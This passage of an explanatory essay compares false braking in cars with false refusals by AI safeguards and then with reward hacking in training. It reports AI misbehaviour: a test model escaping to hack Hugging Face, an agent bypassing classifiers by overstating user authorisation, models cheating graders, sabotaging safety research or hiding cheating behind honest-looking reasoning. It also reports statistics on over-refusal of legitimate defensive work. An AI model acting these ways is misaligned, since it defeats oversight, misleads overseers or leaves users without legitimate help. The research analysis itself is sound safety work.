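| Honda Insight and Passport | January 2025 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | October 2025 | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 |

Carrier Management (2024) describes all 2,876 Honda reports as consumer complaints, but NHTSA counts 1,294 complaints made to the agency, so the total probably includes reports made to Honda. There are about twice as many injury reports as crash reports, which suggests that hard braking hurt some people without a collision. In NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which covers the Insight and Passport, Honda suggests that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many of those customers said dealers could not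 reproduce the fault or told them it was normal.

About 7 per cent of the reports on the trucks involve crashes, the highest share, compared with less than 2 per cent for the cars. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) also lists one report involving a fatality. The manufacturer, Daimler, says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by only 5 mph. The investigation was still active in April 2026, when NHTSA sent Daimler *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

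These percentages overstate the chance that a false activation ends in a crash, because drivers are more likely to report a false activation if they crash. NHTSA has also not confirmed that false braking caused every crash on the list.

In a much larger set of reports, NHTSA identified no collisions. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas, with reports on about 25,900 cars. The braking came from cruise control and driver-assistance features, which NHTSA treats as separate from automatic emergency braking. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

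A brief slowdown like this rarely ends in a crash because the driver behind has time to respond. Suppose a car at 65 mph loses 15 mph over two seconds, and the car behind follows by only half a second, or 48 feet. The gap shrinks to 26 feet by the end of the braking and would close about 1.2 seconds later, so even this driver has about three seconds to respond. Emergency braking is more dangerous because it can be harder and last longer.

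False braking is most dangerous when it is more likely to happen with someone close behind. In August 2024, Cruise recalled software on 1,194 vehicles because they could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024).

Even so, AEB prevents more crashes in cars than it causes. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found from police-reported crashes that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. Suppose that without the system one car in 200 would have such a crash each year. Among 3 million Hondas, AEB would then prevent 7,500 of 15,000 crashes a year. Even if only one false-braking crash in 100 had been reported to NHTSA or Honda, the 47 on record would represent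 4,700 over several years.

The comparison counts crashes without regard to severity, and it doesn't apply to heavy trucks, which behave differently. For cars, the margin is wide enough that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result. False braking raises the risk only when it happens, but part of that risk falls on the people behind, who did not choose the system.

### The federal braking standard

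A regulator that wants AEB to prevent more crashes risks causing more false braking. At 0.8 g, a car needs about 26 feet to stop from 25 mph but 150 feet from 60 mph. To avoid a crash at the higher speed, the software must start braking when the obstacle is almost six times as far away, and at that distance it is harder to tell a stopped car from a shadow or a sign.

In May 2024 NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking in new light vehicles and sets tests for avoiding cars and pedestrians. It also includes two tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more in either test.

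These tests rule out two known causes of false braking, but they can't show how often a system brakes without cause. A car could pass every run and still brake falsely once in 10,000 miles. Many of the Tesla complaints involved shadows on sunny roads, which neither test reproduces. NHTSA described the tests as a baseline when it proposed the rule.

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, is not yet in force. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when it would apply and in what form. NHTSA has proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, because preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that they still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The deadline has not yet changed, although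 the agency's press release of 24 November 2026 is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

The delay would do less harm than it might seem to, because almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic emergency braking and would lack only the stricter performance. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. If it knew how many false activations occur per mile and how often another vehicle then hits the braking car, the agency could set a limit on the rate of false activations.

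## False refusals and blocked help in language models

Safeguards on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a problem much like false braking. They are meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons or break into computers, but they also block some harmless requests. A harmless request can have the same wording as a harmful one, as when a nurse and a poisoner ask about the same overdose.

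Most providers rely on several layers of safeguards. Developers train the model to decline certain requests. Separate programs called classifiers, or filters, check what goes into the model and what comes out. Providers also reserve some abilities for customers whose identity they have verified, and staff may review conversations that the filters flagged.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, describes the model's filters for hacking. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second AI model. Both results determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is blocked, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic offers vetted customers the same underlying model with looser safeguards under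 the name Mythos 5.1.

A harmful request to a language model is like a demand on a shutdown system. If the model's safeguards let the request through, they have failed on demand. Blocking a legitimate request is a spurious trip, which AI researchers call a false refusal or over-refusal.

### Three filters and a million requests

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. It has three independent filters, each of which misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones. One filter alone would let 10 harmful requests through and block about 5,000 legitimate ones.

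If any of the three can block a request, a harmful one passes only when all three miss it:

100 × 0.1³ = 0.1.

But a legitimate request now has to get past all three, so the number wrongly blocked is

999,900 × (1 − 0.995³) ≈ 14,900.

If two of the three must agree before the system blocks anything, a harmful request passes when at least two filters miss it, and a legitimate one is lost when at least two object:

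100 × (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) = 2.8

999,900 × (3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³) ≈ 75.

Letting any single filter block a request therefore stops 2.7 more harmful requests and causes about 14,850 more false refusals, or 5,500 for each harmful request stopped. That is worthwhile if the harmful requests could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they could only produce an offensive joke, so a provider can reasonably use different rules for different topics.

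The rule also determines whether people can check the blocks. When any filter can block, only about one block in 150 is correct, and a reviewer spending two minutes on each would need 500 hours. When two filters must agree, more than half of the 172 blocks are correct, and reviewing them would take six hours.

### Why real filters fail together

Real filters are not independent, because they process the same text and developers often train them on similar examples. Wording that causes one filter to misclassify a request is therefore likely to have the same effect on the others. Attackers can also reword a request until it gets past all of them.

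Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found that language models' errors cluster by subject. They collected 2,390 prompts that students had sent to models during a cyber-defence competition, and compared each prompt with the ten closest to it in meaning. The models had refused 32.7 per cent of the prompts closest to a refused prompt, against 12.3 per cent of those closest to other prompts. The comparison doesn't measure how often two filters make the same mistake.

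The table shows what happens to the example if all three filters share 20 per cent of their errors, an invented figure.

| Rule | Harmful requests passed, independent filters | Same, with 20% shared errors | Legitimate requests blocked, independent filters | Same, with 20% shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Any of three can block | 0.1 | 2.1 | 14,900 | 13,000 |
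| Two of three must agree | 2.8 | 3.9 | 75 | 1,050 |

Shared errors remove most of each rule's advantage, as common-cause failures do in voting systems for industrial sensors. With shared errors, the any-filter rule lets through about 20 times as many harmful requests as before, and the two-of-three rule blocks 14 times as many legitimate ones.

Anthropic puts its filters in sequence instead of having them vote. As Anthropic explains, the first stage passes what it flags to the second instead of refusing it, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. According to a summary by the United Nations University, the first-stage probe in the version published in January 2026 flags about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, but the whole system wrongly blocks only 0.05 per cent. Fewer than one flagged exchange in 100 therefore ends in a false refusal. The weakness is that harmful requests the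 probe misses never reach the second stage, so the probe has to be very sensitive.

### How often models refuse wrongly

The January 2026 system replaced one from 2025. Anthropic reported that in automated tests the older classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which introduced the replacement, reports that the older system was hard to deploy because it refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic and needed 23 per cent more computing power.

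False refusals became more common again when Anthropic released more capable models. The company launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with conservative safeguards that, by Anthropic's count, triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent, because a session can contain many exchanges. The safeguards blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends that choice by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent. It still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin.

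Refusals by the models themselves seem to be rarer, at least in Anthropic's own tests. For the September system card, the company gave its models 61 malicious coding requests and 61 that were benign or dual-use (useful for both attack and defence). It ran each request ten times without the additional filters.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Benign and dual-use requests completed |
|---|---|---|
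| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Opus 5 was the most helpful model but refused the fewest malicious requests. Anthropic had found the same trade-off in June, when Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. The trade-off varies between models. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests equally often, but Sonnet 5 failed on three times as many legitimate requests.

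Outside tests give much higher figures because their designers choose prompts that are likely to provoke a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic over-refusal tests are close to saturated, so they are no longer very informative about recent models. On the harder OR-Bench-Hard set, Opus 5 still failed to answer 23.6 per cent of prompts. The filter in front of it blocked 17.4 per cent, and the model refused another 6.2 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the model's apparent refusals therefore came from the filter, and retraining the model would not prevent them.

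Measured refusal rates also depend on the counting method. Many older studies searched answers for stock phrases of refusal. The same researchers compared that method with judging whole answers. For GPT-5 mini, which often opens with such a phrase and then answers, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 32.8 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent when whole answers were judged. For Opus 5, which tends to refuse in conversational language, the phrase search gave 7.0 per cent, compared with 11.5.

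*RefusalBench* (2026) tested language models on biology research prompts in May. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of the benign ones, although that figure comes from only 12 prompts, each run five times. On the full set, which also includes borderline requests, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 per cent and DeepSeek R1 refused nothing. A model that refuses nothing avoids false refusals but also fails to block misuse. Refusal rates can also depend heavily on how prompts are framed. Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0.6 to 86.7 per cent when the researchers changed the framing.

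### Refusals during a live attack

Most false refusals waste a few minutes while the user rewords the question, tries another model or looks the answer up. A refusal becomes dangerous when the user has little time, no good alternative, and a problem that keeps getting worse. Security staff responding to a computer intrusion can be in that position, and their requests look unusually suspicious because they have to quote the attacker's commands.

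In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The system turned out to be OpenAI's. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that a model under test with its safeguards switched off had escaped and gone looking for the test's answers.

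According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff responding to the incident first asked leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face doesn't name the commercial models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

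Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that changing models after the refusals delayed the response. Hugging Face did not mention any delay or additional damage in its own account, or say whether the intruder was still active when staff began the analysis. The company saw an advantage in the switch, because the attack data and stolen credentials never left its own machines. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

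Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to cope. Bianco, who works on security at Cisco, points out that most organisations couldn't set up their own model during an attack. The same refusal could have left them with days of manual work, which is a plausible harm but a hypothetical one.

The competition that Campbell and colleagues studied comes closest to a measurement. Student teams defended live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 per cent of them overall, a count that includes evasive or uselessly general answers. The rates were highest for some of the most urgent tasks:

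- system hardening, which means closing the openings an attacker could use: 43.8 per cent
- malware analysis: 34.3 per cent
- vulnerability assessment: 22.7 per cent
- incident response: 18.9 per cent

The models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so harder tasks alone did not explain the difference. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, since attackers make such claims too.

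Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters block far less defensive work, including incident response, than Fable 5's did. Fable 5.1's filters still block more than Opus 5's.

None of these security cases shows that a refusal made an attack worse. The evidence on health is thinner. Before the August update, Fable 5's biology filter caught everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but Anthropic mentions no emergency among them. The system passed these questions to a less capable model, so the people who asked still got an answer. For someone describing the signs of a poisoning, that is much better than a refusal.

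### When the replacement model is easier to attack

Passing a blocked request to another model reduces the harm from false refusals, but it also lets safeguards fail in a new way, because the replacement may answer a request that the original model would have refused. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1, with its fallbacks switched on, measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, the same model without them. The fallback models had answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

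This is a non-coherent system in the strict sense, because a working filter contributed to the harmful answer. The filter flagged the request, which moved it to a model that answered. If the filter had missed it, the request would have stayed with the original model, which would have refused.

Anthropic also tested the arrangement with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. On a benchmark of known attacks, the fallback made no difference, as attacks succeeded in 0.06 per cent of the runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07 per cent of those that Fable 5.1 handled. In a different test, an attacking program trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 9.3 per cent of its attempts. According to paddo, Opus 4.8 handled 95 per cent of the requests in that test, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.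 With a stronger attacker, every success again came from the fallback model.

These comparisons probably overstate the difference between the two models. The filter sends Opus 4.8 the requests that look most dangerous, so that model may have faced harder attacks. Emergency shutdowns look dangerous in accident records for the same reason.

The filter may well reduce risk overall. Its main purpose is to keep Fable 5.1's hacking ability away from attackers, and Anthropic found that with the filter on, the model is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 therefore gets less capable help. In a prompt injection attack, though, the victim is the user, and a less robust model puts the user at greater risk. Using a more robust model as the fallback would help with both problems. Refusing outright would completely remove the risk of the fallback model being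 hijacked, but users whose requests were wrongly flagged would again get no help.

### Vetted access

Providers can also let certain customers past the filters, much as an engineer might give operators an override. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for professionals it has vetted. Its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work, although in September it covered Opus 5 and not yet Mythos 5.1.

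Checking a user's account is more reliable than judging what they write, because anyone can claim to be a security researcher. Models that believe the claim help impostors, but distrusting it leaves real defenders without help, as the student competition showed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

An organisation has to be approved for access before it needs the help. ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking, and that nobody compiling such a list can predict who will be attacked next. If a company discovers an intruder on a Saturday, approval the following week comes too late. The provider could open access at once and check afterwards, but an attacker could then report a false emergency and have the safeguards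 lifted for a few hours.

Stolen credentials are another weakness, because a thief with a vetted organisation's key would get the same loosened safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that in October attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool. Some customers had stored the keys to their AI accounts on OpenCode's online platform, and developers then found unauthorised charges.

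Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise advises security teams to plan for refusals when they choose their tools. Any victim of an attack can use a local model at any time without approval. Local models work equally well for attackers, and Bianco argues that attackers already use them and so avoid the filters altogether.

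If that is right, strict filters on commercial models do less to stop hacking than they appear to, while still hindering defenders. The argument is weaker for biology, because a filter prevents more harm when it blocks an ability that people cannot download elsewhere. Anthropic assessed that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else.

### Agents halted halfway through a task

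An agent is a language model that carries out a task through many steps, such as editing files or running commands. Even rare false alarms add up over a long task. If a filter wrongly stops 0.05 per cent of steps, independently of one another, it interrupts about 10 per cent of 200-step tasks. At 0.5 per cent, it interrupts 63 per cent. Because false alarms cluster by subject, a real filter would interrupt fewer ordinary tasks and more security tasks than these figures.

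Benchmark results already show this effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that intervened during some tasks, and paddo points out that none of the listed fields involves hacking. The size of the gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. On two other benchmarks, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened.

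A failed benchmark task hurts nobody, and the real damage described here is inferred rather than drawn from recorded cases. Stopping an agent midway through a task, unlike stopping it before it has changed anything, can leave a system in a state nobody would have chosen. Suppose an agent responding to a break-in has to replace a company's passwords. If a filter stops it after it has cancelled the old passwords but before it has issued new ones, the company's staff are locked out. If the agent has opened a firewall to copy data and the filter stops it before it can close the firewall again, the firewall stays open.

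Campbell and colleagues add that refusals could cause silent failures. A person who gets a refusal knows it and can try again, but an agent might skip the refused step and report the whole job complete, leaving the system exposed. They did not test any agents, so this too is a prediction. It suggests that users should at least see every intervention. Anthropic at first did not tell users when it applied safeguards to requests about developing advanced AI. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it later dropped this practice and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

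Agents sometimes work around a block. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 bypassing safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the blocks were mistaken. Plant operators do much the same when they bypass a shutdown function that trips too often.

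Designers can make a halt less harmful without weakening the filter. They can screen the whole plan before the agent changes anything, when a refusal does little harm. They can also group steps that belong together, such as cancelling and reissuing a password, so that the system either completes them all or undoes them. If a filter has to act partway through the plan, it can pause the agent and alert a person. This requires someone to be available to respond, which was the bottleneck when Waymo's cars all requested confirmation at once.

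## Training measures that hide or worsen the fault they target

Filters and refusals act on a finished model, but developers also try to prevent bad behaviour earlier by changing what a model learns in training. If such a measure fails, it may hide the bad behaviour from tests or teach the model something worse.

### How a model learns to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a well-known early example, in which a boat in a racing game kept circling to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race.

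Reward hacking by language models occurs mostly in programming tasks, where the grader runs tests on the model's code. The code can recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers, or quit with a success signal before any test runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the research institute MIRI, also reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while citing them in their reasoning.

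If the grader can't distinguish cheating from a real solution, an instruction not to cheat doesn't change the score, and training rewards the model for breaking that instruction.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated what else such a model learns. They told models about three ways to fool a grader, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents. In one version, only 1 per cent of the documents concerned reward hacking. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that were open to these exploits, and gave them six tests of other behaviour.

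The models learned to cheat and also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct. Standard safety training made the models behave well in chat, but the misconduct continued in agent tasks.

The most reliable remedy tested was to tell models during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The models still cheated, but they mostly did not start misbehaving in other ways. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting, and developers leave the permission out once training is over. A plausible explanation is that a model learns it is the kind of model that does wrong when it is rewarded for wrongdoing, but not when the rewarded behavior was permitted.

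A larger experiment supports the first half of this account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real environments the company knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It had behaved less badly before this training. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the trained model stayed aligned in tests without a clear grader, which suggests that it was pursuing reward and had not become malicious in general.

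Outside Anthropic, learning to cheat in training has led less consistently to other misaligned behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. Even when the prompt told the models not to use the exploits, they learned to cheat under most settings. In one run without that instruction, the model framed a human colleague in 65 per cent of trials but was misaligned in 5.5 per cent or less on each of the other three tests. The largest model differed little from a version trained on the same tasks with the exploits disabled.

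### Does the prohibition itself do harm?

These results suggest that telling a model not to cheat might be a safety measure that backfires. Let e be the chance that training teaches the model to exploit the grader, and m the chance that this then spreads to other misconduct. If cheating is the only source of the misconduct,

risk = e·m.

A prohibition should lower e, the chance that the model learns to cheat, but it may raise m, the chance that the cheating then spreads, by making the cheating an act of disobedience. Suppose a model always learns to cheat when the prompt permits it, and the cheating spreads in 5 per cent of cases if permitted and 25 per cent if prohibited. With these invented numbers, the prohibition is safer only if it keeps e below 20 per cent. The prohibition does no harm if cheating is impossible, because e is then zero. But if the grader rewards cheating every time,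 e may end up close to 1 regardless of the prompt.

The system is non-coherent in the sense used for the gas pipe, however, only if it fails with the prohibition and works without it. Removing a prohibition leaves a neutral prompt, not one that gives permission. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Their standard prompt described two exploits without forbidding or permitting them, and misconduct still spread. Adding permission reduced it to about the level found in models trained on a version of the tasks without the exploits. This result shows that permission can protect a model, but it does not establish that a prohibition harms one.

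Golechha and colleagues made the more direct comparison, training one small model under six prompt wordings that ranged from forbidding the exploits to requesting them. The model learned to cheat under all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. The permissive wordings produced the most misconduct on two tests, the opposite of the original result. This is weak evidence against permission, because each wording was run only once and the model showed little misconduct overall. It does not support the claim that prohibitions do harm.

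That claim is therefore still a hypothesis. Fixing the grader avoids the question because it removes the reward for cheating under any wording, but fixing the grader for every task is hard. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as exploitable grading and broken tasks.

### A lesson that made matters worse

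Jose and Stastny also tested a measure that did backfire. Permission in a prompt works only while the developer controls the training, so they tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in training tasks.

The documents had their intended effect on every direct check. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. During reinforcement learning, however, it learned to cheat sooner than a model that had never seen the documents, and it behaved worse afterwards. On a combined misconduct score, where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

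The documents alone had already increased misconduct on one test, in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Leaving that test out did not change the conclusion. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. They used one model and one set of tasks, so other models may respond differently. But a developer who relied on the direct checks would have approved a measure that increased the harm.

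### Remedies that hide the fault

A remedy can also reduce misconduct in tests but leave it in place elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on code with deliberate security holes, training known to cause broad misconduct. They applied several remedies and asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Then they asked the same questions with a cue resembling the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as code.

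| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in 10% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Train on 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Say that the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

In this experiment, training on ordinary conversations after the harmful data removed most of the fault, while mixing those conversations into the harmful data mainly hid it. Both models would have passed a test that used only the general questions.

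A training prompt that permits a fault can also hide it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that led them to call themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when a particular format appeared. Adding a prompt during training that told the model to adopt an unexpected character nearly eliminated this behaviour when the prompt was later absent, but the rate rose to almost 100 per cent when the prompt was present. Some models even called themselves Hitler when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. With the prompt present, the remedy made the model worse than no remedy would have, so this system is non-coherent, even though the remedy helped in ordinary use.

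These experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. When given the training prompt in a separate test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after learning from its own answers, and 21.6 per cent after learning from another model's. Real reinforcement learning may therefore leave less hidden misconduct, though probably still some.

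Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, raise a related objection to the evidence that permission helps: a model may tie what it learns to any fixed text in the training prompt and behave differently when testers remove that text. In some of their experiments, an irrelevant sentence also reduced misconduct, and varying the wording of the permission removed much of its benefit. They could not say how much of the published effect this explains. It probably explains less of Jose and Stastny's result, because Jose and Stastny trained their models on a long fixed prompt whether or not it included the permission.

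The reasoning that models write before answering can also mislead. Golechha and colleagues added a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Some models then cheated while their reasoning still described an honest attempt. The team measured less misconduct with the term, but warns that the misconduct may only have been harder to detect. They compared few runs, so the term's role is uncertain.

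### A weak measure is not a harmful one

Rejecting an AI agent's cheat may not discourage other agents that see the cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams of AI agents, with about 20,000 agents in all. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that an honest solution would fail. The instructions forbade working around the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

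Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted. Vaid then had an AI reviewer judge the submissions. It rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) who saw them in the team's shared record still cheated.

The agents working alone had seen no cheat, so the difference between 34 and 7 per cent mixes the effect of the rejection with the effect of the example, and doesn't show that rejection encourages cheating. A fair comparison shows agents the same cheat with and without the rejection. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Rejection therefore helped, but not enough to remove the danger of leaving the cheat where other agents could read it.

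A chat message from an honest agent about the faulty test worked better. When the record carried no labels, the message cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

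### Whether fixing small failures removes warnings

A measure that does stop small failures may also hide the fault that causes them. Developers can tell from minor cheating that something is wrong with the training. If they suppress the cheating without removing its cause, the first sign of trouble may be a serious incident.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model cheats in 100 small ways for every serious incident, and that monitors catch one small cheat in 20. The chance of at least one warning before the incident is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If a fix removes 95 of the 100 small cheats but does not make serious incidents rarer, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the fix also makes serious incidents 20 times rarer, there are still 100 small cheats for each serious incident, and a warning beforehand is as likely as it was without the fix. The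 argument depends on whether a fix suppresses small failures more than serious ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. These small failures were a useful warning, and the company discarded three days of training and changed the environments responsible. If a developer instead penalises the visible signs of misconduct, the model can learn to conceal it.

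A warning may also fail to show how serious the problem is. Anthropic later examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Nobody had suppressed the milder forms of this recklessness, and Anthropic had described them in earlier reports, but its pre-release checks did not reveal misconduct this severe.

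Leaving small failures in place is also risky, because rewarded cheating can itself lead to worse misconduct. Recent progress doesn't seem limited to suppressing small failures. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, severe actions also fell from about 80 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30 per cent with two newer models. This drop is weak evidence about real behaviour, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

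The lost-warning argument is plausible but lacks a direct test. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, suppress small failures in only one, and compare how soon developers find a serious fault in each. Meanwhile, developers can look for warnings without waiting for failures in real use. For example, Anthropic's new checks include a security exercise with no permitted solution, so a model can either stop or go beyond what the exercise allows.
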